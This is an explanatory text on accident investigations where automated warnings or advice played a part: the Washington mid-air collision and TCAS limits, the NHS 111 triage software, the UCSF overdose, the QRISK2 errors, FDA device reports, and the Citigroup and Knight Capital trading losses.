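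The controller's words were a clearer problem than his timing. FAA rules required him to warn an aircraft that was unsafely close to another, give the other's position and, if feasible, suggest a manoeuvre, ending with the word "immediately". He instead asked the helicopter crew a question that did not tell them where to look, and he gave the jet's crew no warning. The NTSB found that a standard safety alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision.

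It also explained why he might have resorted to a question. He was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies. Asking a question takes less thought than working out a position and a manoeuvre. The instructor pilot had already assured him that he could see the jet, and such assurances had nearly always proved reliable. A more urgent alert might have made the controller doubt this assurance, but it would have had to outweigh a pilot telling him twice that there was no problem.

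### Why the jet's crew received no instruction

The jet was 448 feet above the ground when its TCAS issued the traffic advisory. During a descent, TCAS blocks resolution advisories below 900 feet, so the crew heard "Traffic, traffic" but got no instruction to climb or level off. The airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They were also busy flying a turning approach at night, and the announcement did not say where the helicopter was.

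Designers had set the limit to prevent nuisance alerts. In early versions of TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alerts can now be filtered out, but nobody lowered the limit.

The NTSB used simulations to test what other equipment would have done. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, would have given the jet's crew a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but it would not have given a resolution advisory either because it has the same height limit. When the investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet, the crew would have received a resolution advisory, and the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. That figure depends on the crew obeying the advisory, which the NTSB thought probable because the airline trained its pilots to follow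 resolution advisories even against a controller's instructions.

The helicopter had no built-in traffic warning system. Its pilots had tablets whose software could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots rarely watched the tablets on these low routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

### A probable cause that starts with the route

The NTSB's probable cause statements for the Midway overrun, the Uber crash and the two BlueCruise crashes begin with the pilots or the driver. Its statement for this collision begins with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had failed to review the route regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The NTSB then lists the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation", which depends on pilots' eyesight rather than on a machine.

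The statement then names the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's degraded performance under a high workload, and the Army's failure to ensure that its pilots knew about altimeter errors. Those errors had led the crew to fly above the route's maximum height. The statement lists the limitations of both aircraft's warning systems only as contributing factors and does not mention the design of the tower's conflict alert.

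The evidence against the FAA went beyond this one accident. Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar data showed 348 encounters in which aeroplanes and helicopters on two of the local routes came within 500 feet of each other. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a group that included tower controllers proposed moving or removing this section of the route. The group later asked the FAA to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used the term "hotspot" only for ground movements.

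In a concurring statement, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy wrote that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". The probable cause, however, describes the crew's and the tower team's failures as causal. The counterfactual test supports including them. If the helicopter crew had identified the right aircraft, they would probably have avoided it, even with the route's faults. But moving the route would have protected every crew that flew it, including those that made the same mistake.

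### Changing the alerts

The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the collision. Several would change what pilots and controllers see and hear:

| Warning at the time | Change the NTSB wants |
|---|---|
| The tower's conflict alert looks and sounds the same for every conflict | Alerts that reflect severity, with training for controllers |
| TCAS announces only "Traffic, traffic" | A spoken direction, relative height and distance, and whether the other aircraft is climbing or descending |
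| TCAS symbols do not show which way other aircraft are heading | Symbols that show direction of travel |
| Resolution advisories stop below 900 feet in a descent | A study of lower limits for ACAS X, then compulsory changes if they are safe |
| Airliners carry TCAS | ACAS X on new and existing airliners |
| The helicopter has no built-in traffic warnings | A traffic display with alerts that the crew can hear, and later a version of ACAS X for helicopters |

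The change to the tower's alert may be harder than it sounds. An FAA manager told the NTSB that available software could use different colours or sounds for the three calculations. That would show controllers how the computer had detected a conflict, but not how dangerous the conflict was.

Lowering the height limit for resolution advisories could also bring back the nuisance alerts that the limit was meant to prevent. FAA studies suggest that ACAS X produces 65% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but its standard version has the same height limits. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study lower limits before requiring them.

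## Clinical decision support: case investigations and incident reports

Clinical decision support is software that advises health staff about a particular patient. It may warn of a dangerous dose, estimate someone's risk of a heart attack or set how soon a caller should speak to a doctor. When harm follows, investigators have less evidence than after an air accident, because hospitals have no equivalent of a cockpit voice recorder. The patient was usually already ill, so investigators also have to work out how the illness would have progressed anyway.

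### William Mead and the telephone triage software

William Mead died in Cornwall, England, on 14 December 2014, aged 12 months. A chest infection had led to sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. The day before he died, his mother had phoned NHS 111, the health service's advice line. Its call advisers have no clinical training. They read out questions from a program called NHS Pathways, which uses the answers to determine what care the caller needs and how soon.

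NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) reconstructs William's last two days. On Friday afternoon a family doctor (GP) found a temperature of 40°C but no other sign of serious illness, did not measure his heart rate and sent him home. His mother rang 111 at about 4 p.m. on Saturday, and the 14-minute call ended with advice that a clinician should speak to her within six hours. An out-of-hours GP phoned at 6.52 p.m., when William was asleep. He offered an appointment, but when William's mother asked his opinion, he advised letting William sleep. She found William not breathing the next morning.

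The six-hour result depended partly on what the adviser entered and partly on what the program could ask:

- Pain. The adviser's opening notes said "severe pain", which the mother had not mentioned. The adviser later answered "No" to a question about abdominal pain. A "Yes" would have produced a two-hour result.
- Limpness. The mother said that William was not floppy but was limp, and that his arm flopped down if she picked it up. The adviser did not ask more.
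- Behaviour. She also said that he was "just staring into space". Again the adviser did not follow it up.
- Temperature. William's had dropped after a day and a half of fever. A sharp drop can be a sign of sepsis, but the program could not pick it up.
- Crying. William is audible throughout the recording, but nothing in the program covered background sounds.

Although the output followed correctly from the answers entered, it was bad advice. The panel that wrote the report thought the adviser should have probed further and brought in a clinician, but it found no serious failing. Trainers had told advisers not to deviate from the script, so the adviser had little freedom beyond asking for help.

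The panel also considered what a two-hour result would have changed. It concluded that a GP who phoned within two hours would have heard William crying and probably recognised a child in distress. This is less certain than it sounds, because a GP who phoned just before the deadline, at about 6.15 p.m., would have done so less than 40 minutes before the actual call, and the report doesn't give the time William fell asleep. The report also says elsewhere that the effect of a two-hour result "can only be surmised".

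There is a stronger case that the Friday consultation contributed to William's death, because a referral then would have taken him straight to hospital. The panel concluded that the GP should have referred him. An expert told the inquest that even then an urgent referral would have given William "a very good chance" of survival. The panel went further, writing that acting differently at any of the missed opportunities would probably have saved him.

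NHS England halted its inquiry after the GP practice had audited its own care, because the death appeared to be from natural causes, and restarted it only after the inquest in June 2015. The findings then changed between versions of the report. The government apologised in Parliament when the first version came out in January 2016 (Parallel Parliament, 2016). Pulse's *NHS 111 ‘not sensitive enough’ to pick up potentially fatal conditions* reported that the review blamed, among other things, pressure on GPs to prescribe fewer antibiotics and send fewer patients to hospital. In the final version, published in May, the panel wrote that the GPs had not cited such pressure and that it had no direct evidence of it.

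NHS England (2016) agreed to change the software. One new rule would send a child under one who felt cold or clammy to an emergency department within an hour, even without other symptoms. William had turned one 16 days before the call, so the rule would not have covered him. For children aged one to five, the new version explained the question about confusion more fully, and a positive answer led to care within two hours, which might have caught William, who was staring into space. None of the listed changes added a question about whether a high temperature had suddenly dropped. Coroners have continued to raise concerns about the program, and HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 reports since 2015 in which they did so.

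### A 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, staff at a hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 antibiotic tablets at once instead of the one he needed. UCSF (2015) discussed the error openly in an interview with Robert Wachter, the head of its hospital medicine division, whose book *The Digital Doctor* centers on it.

The doctor wanted to prescribe one double-strength tablet of Septra, a dose of 160 mg, twice a day. Two hospital policies got in the way, as Isegoria, a blog that quotes Wachter's account, shows. One made doctors order by weight, in milligrams per kilogram, for any child under 40 kg, and the boy weighed 38.6 kg. Under the other, the pharmacist had to ask the doctor to re-enter the order in milligrams. The doctor typed 160, but the computer took it as milligrams per kilogram, according to The Doctor Weighs In's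 *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*. The dose became

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg,

which is 38.6 tablets, and the order came out at 38½. The size of the overdose was simply the boy's weight in kilograms. In a smaller child the same slip would have produced a smaller overdose, which staff might have found harder to spot.

Ophthalmology Business (2017) recounts that the doctor dismissed an overdose alert. Wachter's chapter *The Pharmacist* explains that a pharmacist had to approve every order on the children's wards before it reached a nurse. The pharmacist approved this one, and a robot packed the tablets. Rough Type, a technology blog, argues that a person packing them by hand would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

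According to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), the nurse thought the dose seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She then scanned the barcode on the first tablet, which confirmed the dose, and gave the boy all the tablets. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

According to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), the hospital's own analysis found problems beyond the typing mistake: an overly complex ordering program, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, a busy pharmacy with many distractions, alert fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

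The Hospitalist describes the case as one in which the system flagged the dose at each step and a person let it pass each time. That fits the doctor's alert but not what happened later. The robot did not flag the dose, and the barcode scan confirmed to the nurse that it was right. A barcode check compares the medicine with the order, so it will confirm a wrong dose if the order is wrong. The nurse had her own doubt and the scan to go on, and she could not have known that the scan was no evidence that the dose was safe.

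Her account is also unusually good evidence of reliance because it describes what she thought before and after the computer's answer. She was recalling events after a disaster, but her account is easier to believe because it does not flatter her.

The number she trusted had begun as a person's typing error. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP’s Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a near miss of the same kind. A physician read "U-100", the name of an insulin formulation, as a dose of 100 units and entered that dose. Colleagues who see such a figure on a screen may assume the computer calculated it and forget that someone typed it.

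### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. A doctor quoted by Ophthalmology Business said he might see an alert like the UCSF one five to ten times a day. In a discussion published in BMJ (2022), one participant said that health professionals commonly override prescribing alerts, but others still thought electronic prescribing was safer than the alternative. A 2009 British study found errors in about 9% of prescriptions by junior doctors.

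Overriding an alert can be sensible. Suppose a doctor gets 1,000 overdose alerts in a year, and five of them concern a real danger. A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it will be right 995 times. An investigator looking into one of the other five cases knows that the alert mattered, but to the doctor it may have looked like all the rest. Washington's air traffic controllers had the same difficulty with their conflict alert.

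"Alert fatigue" can be as circular an explanation as "complacency" if the only evidence for it is the dismissed alert. Hospital software can provide better evidence because it can log overrides. Investigators can find out how many alerts the doctor had seen that day, how often colleagues dismissed the same type, and whether the alert for a 39-fold overdose looked different from the alert for a trivial one. If almost everyone dismissed that type of alert, disciplining one doctor will do little to protect future patients.

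### Wrong heart-risk scores in SystmOne

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Many English GPs used a version built into SystmOne, a patient-record system made by TPP. In April 2016 TPP found errors in how the calculator translated codes in patients' records into inputs. In *QRISK2 review process*, Geddes told GPs on behalf of NHS England that scores since 2009 might have been wrong. The fault did not affect doctors who had cleared the form and typed in the details by hand, or who had used the online version.

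According to Management in Practice, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) heard about the fault on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that TPP disabled the calculator at the regulator's direction. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) announced that TPP had fixed the fault, and said that scores could have been too high or too low and that the overall risk to patients was low. The agency had earlier referred to "a limited number of patients". Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) put the number at up to 270,000.

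Most of those errors probably didn't affect treatment. GPs consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for patients whose risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 20% until 2014 and has been 10% since. If a patient's true risk was 17% and the displayed risk was 14%, both figures were below the old threshold and above the new one. But before 2014, a patient with a true risk of 21% and a displayed risk of 19% could have missed out on treatment.

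TPP therefore designed reports that recalculated scores and picked out patients who had crossed a threshold. NHS England's clinical directors suggested that GPs review them in this order:

1. Patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that put them at high risk regardless of the score.
2. Patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%.
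3. Patients on statins whose score had gone from 10% or more to below 10%.
4. Patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more.

If a patient had moved to a practice with a different record system, a national data centre would trace them and send both scores to the new GP.

The new scores helped GPs decide on treatment, but they could not isolate the effect of the coding error, because they used current data. A score might have risen from 18% to 22% because the error had been corrected, because the patient was five years older, or for both reasons. For a patient on statins, a low new score might mean that the drug was working rather than that the patient had never needed it. Geddes's letter advised GPs to tell such patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score.

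TPP could have separated the effect of the fault from the effect of time passing by running the corrected calculator on each record as it stood on the day of the original score. Even if done perfectly, this would have identified only wrong advice. To show harm, investigators would also need to know whether the GP would have offered a statin, whether the patient would have taken it, and whether it would have prevented the heart attack.

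That last step alone would defeat most individual claims. Suppose, in another invented example, that statins cut the ten-year risk for a group of patients from 20% to 15%. Of every 100 untreated patients, 20 have a heart attack or stroke, and statins would have prevented 5 of these. For any one of the 20, if statins never cause such an event, the probability that treatment would have prevented it is

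(20 − 15) / 20 = 25%.

This is far below both the civil standard and the ATSB's 66%. But if the fault had left 10,000 such patients without statins, it would have caused about 500 heart attacks and strokes. An inquiry could therefore be almost certain that the software had harmed people without being able to identify any of them.

### How device reports reach the FDA

Regulators try to find such patterns by pooling reports. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps them in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting rules. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that may involve their devices, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally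 have 30 days, or five if the danger calls for urgent action. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

The system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices, filed between 2010 and 2023, and found that none gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

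The categories are also unreliable. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of a home glucose meter, and in both cases the family had indicated that the device was not involved. Across the database, deaths are also often filed under other categories. In a study described by Healthcare Dive, 23% of reports on patients who had died carried a label other than "death".

MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device. Two products, the glucose meter and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the 943 reports. These products may be unsafe, very widely used, or made by companies that report conscientiously.

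Some failures of advice will never produce a report. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the software has not necessarily malfunctioned, because it also implied a 20% chance of that. But if it gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, and no single case would reveal it. Doctors who find a program useless may also ignore it, which is not a reportable event.

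### What the pooled reports contain

MAUDE does not mark which devices use AI, so researchers have to match reports to lists of AI products, and their totals differ as a result. An early analysis covered 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. According to a summary in the 2026 review *From model failure to system harm*, 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for care delivery, and 4% were near misses. Few of the reports concerned advice; 184 were about one model of mammography machine, mostly its mechanical faults, and 25 were about algorithm errors.

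The researchers attributed 248 events to the device and 18 to how people used it. But 10 of the 18 use problems led to harm (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Reporting rules may partly explain this difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody is harmed, but a harmless misunderstanding is likely to go unreported, which would make use problems look more harmful than they are.

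Five of the use problems involved a home heart monitor that displayed a normal rhythm to people who were having heart attacks. One person delayed going to hospital as a result. The monitor had not malfunctioned, because it detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack. The manufacturer called these events use errors and pointed to the instructions. An investigator interested in prevention would also ask what a frightened person with chest pain was likely to understand by "normal".

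Later studies have larger samples but the same weaknesses. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 adverse events for 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. It found none for the other 655 devices, but that is weak evidence that they are safe, especially as manufacturers had reported no safety assessment for 72% of the 691 devices studied.

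Researchers have also studied recalls, which at least show that a company or regulator thought a problem needed correcting. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 study in which 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) combined recalls with MAUDE reports, sorting the reports into 27 kinds of device problem, one of which is software. Researchers can use codes like these to count software faults across thousands of reports, but not to tell whether a doctor saw the faulty output or acted on it.

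### AI-assisted surgical navigation

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes incident reports about the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports in the system's first three years or so, including one of an injury. In 2021 Acclarent added machine learning, which identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses. By November 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more reports, and at least 10 people had been injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

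Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery are suing. One lawsuit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before AI was added. The other alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify these claims.

Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It also said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI.

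Integra is right about what the reports alone can prove, and the FDA gives a similar caution. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021, and publicity or lawsuits can prompt reports. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations that led to lawsuits, so the software is not the only thing the two cases share. But the company's second claim goes further than its first, and reports this thin cannot show whether the AI contributed.

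Better evidence would have to come from the operations themselves. An investigator would need to know which AI functions were on, what position the screen showed and where the instrument actually was. A lawyer for one patient told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". We would expect this if the display had misled him, but he might have written the same if he had misjudged the instrument's position for another reason. A court order keeps the records from the public.

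Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of those reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen alleged that heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said its device had missed only one, and attributed some of the other incidents to "user confusion" or to problems displaying data rather than to the AI. That distinction may not matter much to the patient, since a doctor can't act on a correct result that the screen doesn't show.

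### English investigators and coroners

England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has so far said more about record and prescribing systems than about AI. In November 2025 it reviewed 63 of its own investigations involving electronic patient records. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to patient safety, watchdog warns* gives the example of a four-year-old girl who was prescribed the wrong dose of a blood-thinning drug. HSSIB found that such risks had persisted despite national recommendations.

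HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, published in May 2026, examines how hospitals buy and upgrade prescribing software. *AI scribes in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, summarises a central finding of the report, that national checks do not adequately oversee whether organisations comply with digital safety standards. Hospitals bear much of the risk, and HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* calls for more help for them to get digital safety expertise.

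HSSIB has since begun its first investigation of ambient voice technology, AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The investigation will examine how these tools have contributed or could contribute to harm, and who is accountable for their safety. HSSIB expects to publish in summer 2027. The doctor who approves a wrong note may remember what the patient said, but the note can still mislead other doctors who rely on it later.

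One coroner told a software supplier that its failure to address a known fault posed a risk of future deaths, according to HSJ's *Major tech supplier warned over risk to patients*. AI will make such inquests harder. *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, points out that a coroner must first work out who can give evidence about the system. A doctor can testify about reading its output but probably not about how the system produced it, so the coroner may also need an expert.

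### "The clinician remains responsible"

Professional bodies and software companies agree that the final decision belongs to a person. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence". According to Healthcare Brew (2025), its guidance is that AI should not make the decisions or operate without oversight by a health professional. During the QRISK2 incident, TPP told Pulse that the calculator was an "advisory tool".

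There is a good case for this rule. The clinician can see the patient and has information that the software lacks. QRISK2, for example, is unsuitable for people over 85 or with type 1 diabetes, so a GP has to recognise these patients and disregard the score. The rule also gives the patient someone to question who, unlike a program, owes them a professional duty. And it discourages people from assuming that somebody else has checked. At UCSF the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each had a chance to stop the overdose, and feeling less personally responsible would probably not have helped them do so.

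The rule assigns what Porter and colleagues call role responsibility, the duties that come with a job. Investigators go wrong when they use it to explain what happened, because it does not settle whether the advice was a cause. If an inquiry ends once it establishes that the doctor signed the order, nobody retrieves the alert log, tests the software or finds out whether other doctors received the same output. The QRISK2 fault went undiscovered for about seven years. An inquiry into any single heart attack in that time could have correctly recorded that the GP had decided against statins, but missed the wrong score behind the decision.

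The rule also assumes that the clinician can check the advice. A doctor can recognise that 38½ tablets is absurd, and the nurse nearly acted on that thought. A GP can't tell by looking at a patient that a risk of 19% should be 21%. One GP told Pulse that QRISK2 was "the tool we've been told to use". A surgeon working through the nose uses navigation because there may be no direct view of an artery. The call adviser in William Mead's case was not a clinician and had instructions to keep to the script.

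## Trading losses: warnings, models and the people who acted on them

After trading accidents, regulators have mostly pursued the firm, whereas in medicine, professional bodies hold the clinician responsible for acting on a computer's advice. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading company meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion, and dismissed hundreds of warnings about it. Two British regulators fined the company more than £61 million. Their published findings don't name the trader or accuse the trader of breaking a rule.

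### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader's desk sold clients products that track share indices, then bought or sold the underlying shares to offset the risk. That morning it needed to sell some European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order system.

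The order form had separate boxes for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million in the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. An employee of Mizuho Securities had made a similar mistake in the 2005 J-Com share order by swapping the price and the quantity.

The trader did check the order. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the price of the index to show the basket's value. The data feed that supplied the price had failed, and the system used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million, and the minus sign may not have looked odd on a sale. Several other fields showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

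The false figure was automated advice, and it best explains why the trader felt sure of the order. The FCA described the fault but did not list it among the firm's breaches.

### 711 warnings in one window

The order system enforced its limits with soft and hard blocks. A soft block is automated advice, because it warns the trader, who can dismiss the warning and carry on. A hard block acts automatically by cancelling the order, and the trader cannot override it.

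At 8.56 a.m. the system opened a single window containing 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and the trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read them all. The list mixed warnings about hard blocks with warnings about soft ones. The options below the list were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down.

One of the hidden warnings should have been decisive. The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket (its "wave notional"), and this basket was more than 4,000 times that limit. But the system could not calculate the total without market data, so the warning read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of British banks, the trader would have had to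 scroll to the bottom of the list to read it. The missing data had undermined both the trader's own check and the warning that might have caught the mistake.

A second window, for final confirmation, then showed the number of remaining orders (291) and their total value (about $196 billion). The total was roughly 3,400 times what the trader intended, but the trader clicked "OK".

This is the strongest evidence that the trader was careless, because the figure was correct and was not buried in a long list. But the trader had already checked the order and seen the expected number, and people who have just confirmed something tend to read the next confirmation less closely.

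From then on, execution was automatic. The orders went to a trading system, where an algorithm split them into small sales to spread over the day. Other controls stopped most of them:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancel the largest orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refuses orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
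| The trading system suspends orders after selling begins | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remain free to trade until the trader cancels them | 42 | $24.6bn |

Because the algorithm worked gradually, it sold only $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. One European index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. At 9.07 the trader opened a different screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9.10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

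### Fifty-eight hard blocks or sixty-five

The regulators give different figures for the hard blocks, and neither explains the difference. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 among the 711 warnings, while the FCA wrote that hard blocks had stopped 58 orders.

The larger figure may include the seven orders that the trading system refused later. The FCA (2024) combined the two groups this way in its press release, giving the blocked orders a total value of $255 billion ($248 billion plus $7 billion).

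More likely, one regulator was counting warnings and the other was counting orders. The order system had two hard limits for each stock, $2 billion and 200 million shares, and an order that exceeded both could have produced two warnings. If seven of the 58 orders produced two each, the window would have contained 65 hard-block warnings. This explanation fits the timing better, because the trading system refused its seven orders only after the trader had dismissed the window.

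### What the regulators said about the firm and the trader

Both regulators thought the most important failure was the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA wrote that with such a block in London "the trading incident would not have occurred". This counterfactual finding is unusually secure because it requires only comparing the $444 billion basket with the $4 billion limit, not predicting anyone's behaviour.

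The regulators could be less sure what effect the design of the warning window had. The FCA criticised the firm for mixing both kinds of warning in one list and for letting traders override the soft ones without reading them. It added that a good design lets traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order. The FCA did not claim that a better window would have stopped this trader, and the trader's click on the final confirmation suggests that it might not have.

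They also found failures in the monitoring. The team that normally watched the desk's orders was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market was falling, those colleagues phoned other desks and consulted newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

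The regulators were restrained in their criticism of the trader. The FCA wrote that the trader "did not appreciate their inputting error" and had checked only one of the fields that showed the basket's value. The Prudential Regulation Authority was more direct, calling the input error the "immediate cause", but added that the firm's controls should have prevented the orders from reaching the market. It also noted that the trader, not the monitoring teams, had discovered the mistake. The trade press emphasised the trader's error, as in The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*.

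Evidence from before the accident supports the regulators' emphasis. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether traders in the region had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. Three months later, a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of window without noticing that the system had wrongly put price limits on an order. The trader said the window often appeared because of problems with market data. As with the conflict alert in Washington's control tower, people had learned that most warnings did not matter. This evidence of alert fatigue does not depend on the accident it is used to explain.

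### Knight Capital's 97 unread emails

At the American brokerage Knight Capital, nobody was responsible for reading the warnings. On 1 August 2012 the firm lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an incomplete software update.

Knight was updating its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the update. That server still held an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran the old function.

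Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting function to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders long after it should have stopped, turning 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

All of this happened automatically, but there had been a warning beforehand. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The error came from the missed server and affected a separate set of orders, for trading before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

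The SEC treated the unread emails as a control failure because the rule it was enforcing requires brokers with direct market access to have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The SEC did not have to show that an employee had been careless. Knight had the information it needed about an hour and a half before trading opened, but had no procedure for getting that information to someone whose job was to act on it. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* pointed out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so this order was one of the few ways for other brokers to learn what the rule covered.

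The SEC was more cautious about causation. It wrote that including the emails in Knight's monitoring "could have prevented the events of August 1", and it made similar claims about having a second technician check the update and about retesting Power Peg in 2005. To prevent the loss, someone reading the emails would have had to recognise the name of a function unused for nine years, suspect the update and find the missed server before 9.30.

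The staff's actions during the crisis give some reason for doubt. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. But they made this mistake without using the emails, which named the faulty function. A calm technician who had read the emails and had 89 minutes to respond might well have done better.

Knight's staff also had a display of the firm's trading positions. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The display did not show the limit or sound an alarm when the account exceeded it, so whoever was watching had to know the limit already. The display also lagged on busy days. The SEC objected that Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders automatically.

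In both cases, the regulators' main remedy was to replace advice with automatic action. This suits trading better than medicine, because a bank that wrongly blocks a large order may lose some money or annoy a client, whereas a hospital system that wrongly blocks an unusual dose could deprive a patient of treatment. Someone also has to keep the limits on automatic blocks up to date. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup loosened one automatic control so that it suspended trading in a stock only after a 15% price move instead of 5%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 accident.

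### The London Whale and the risk model

JPMorgan's London Whale losses of 2012 built up over months. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The "London Whale" was a London trader whose positions were large enough to move the market. The people who chose these trades received advice that included an estimate of the risk.

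That estimate was value at risk (VaR), the amount a portfolio might lose in a day under ordinary conditions. Losses should exceed JPMorgan's VaR figure on only 5 days in 100. The bank set limits on VaR, but these worked like soft blocks because senior managers could raise them. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit, and at the end of that month it adopted a new model that cut the figure roughly in half.

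The new model was faulty. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank's internal task force found an error in a formula that lowered the VaR. The modeller had intended to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so each change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, for example, the correct result would be

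4 / 102 = 3.9%,

but the spreadsheet would give

4 / 204 = 2.0%.

The model therefore treated the market as calmer than it was.

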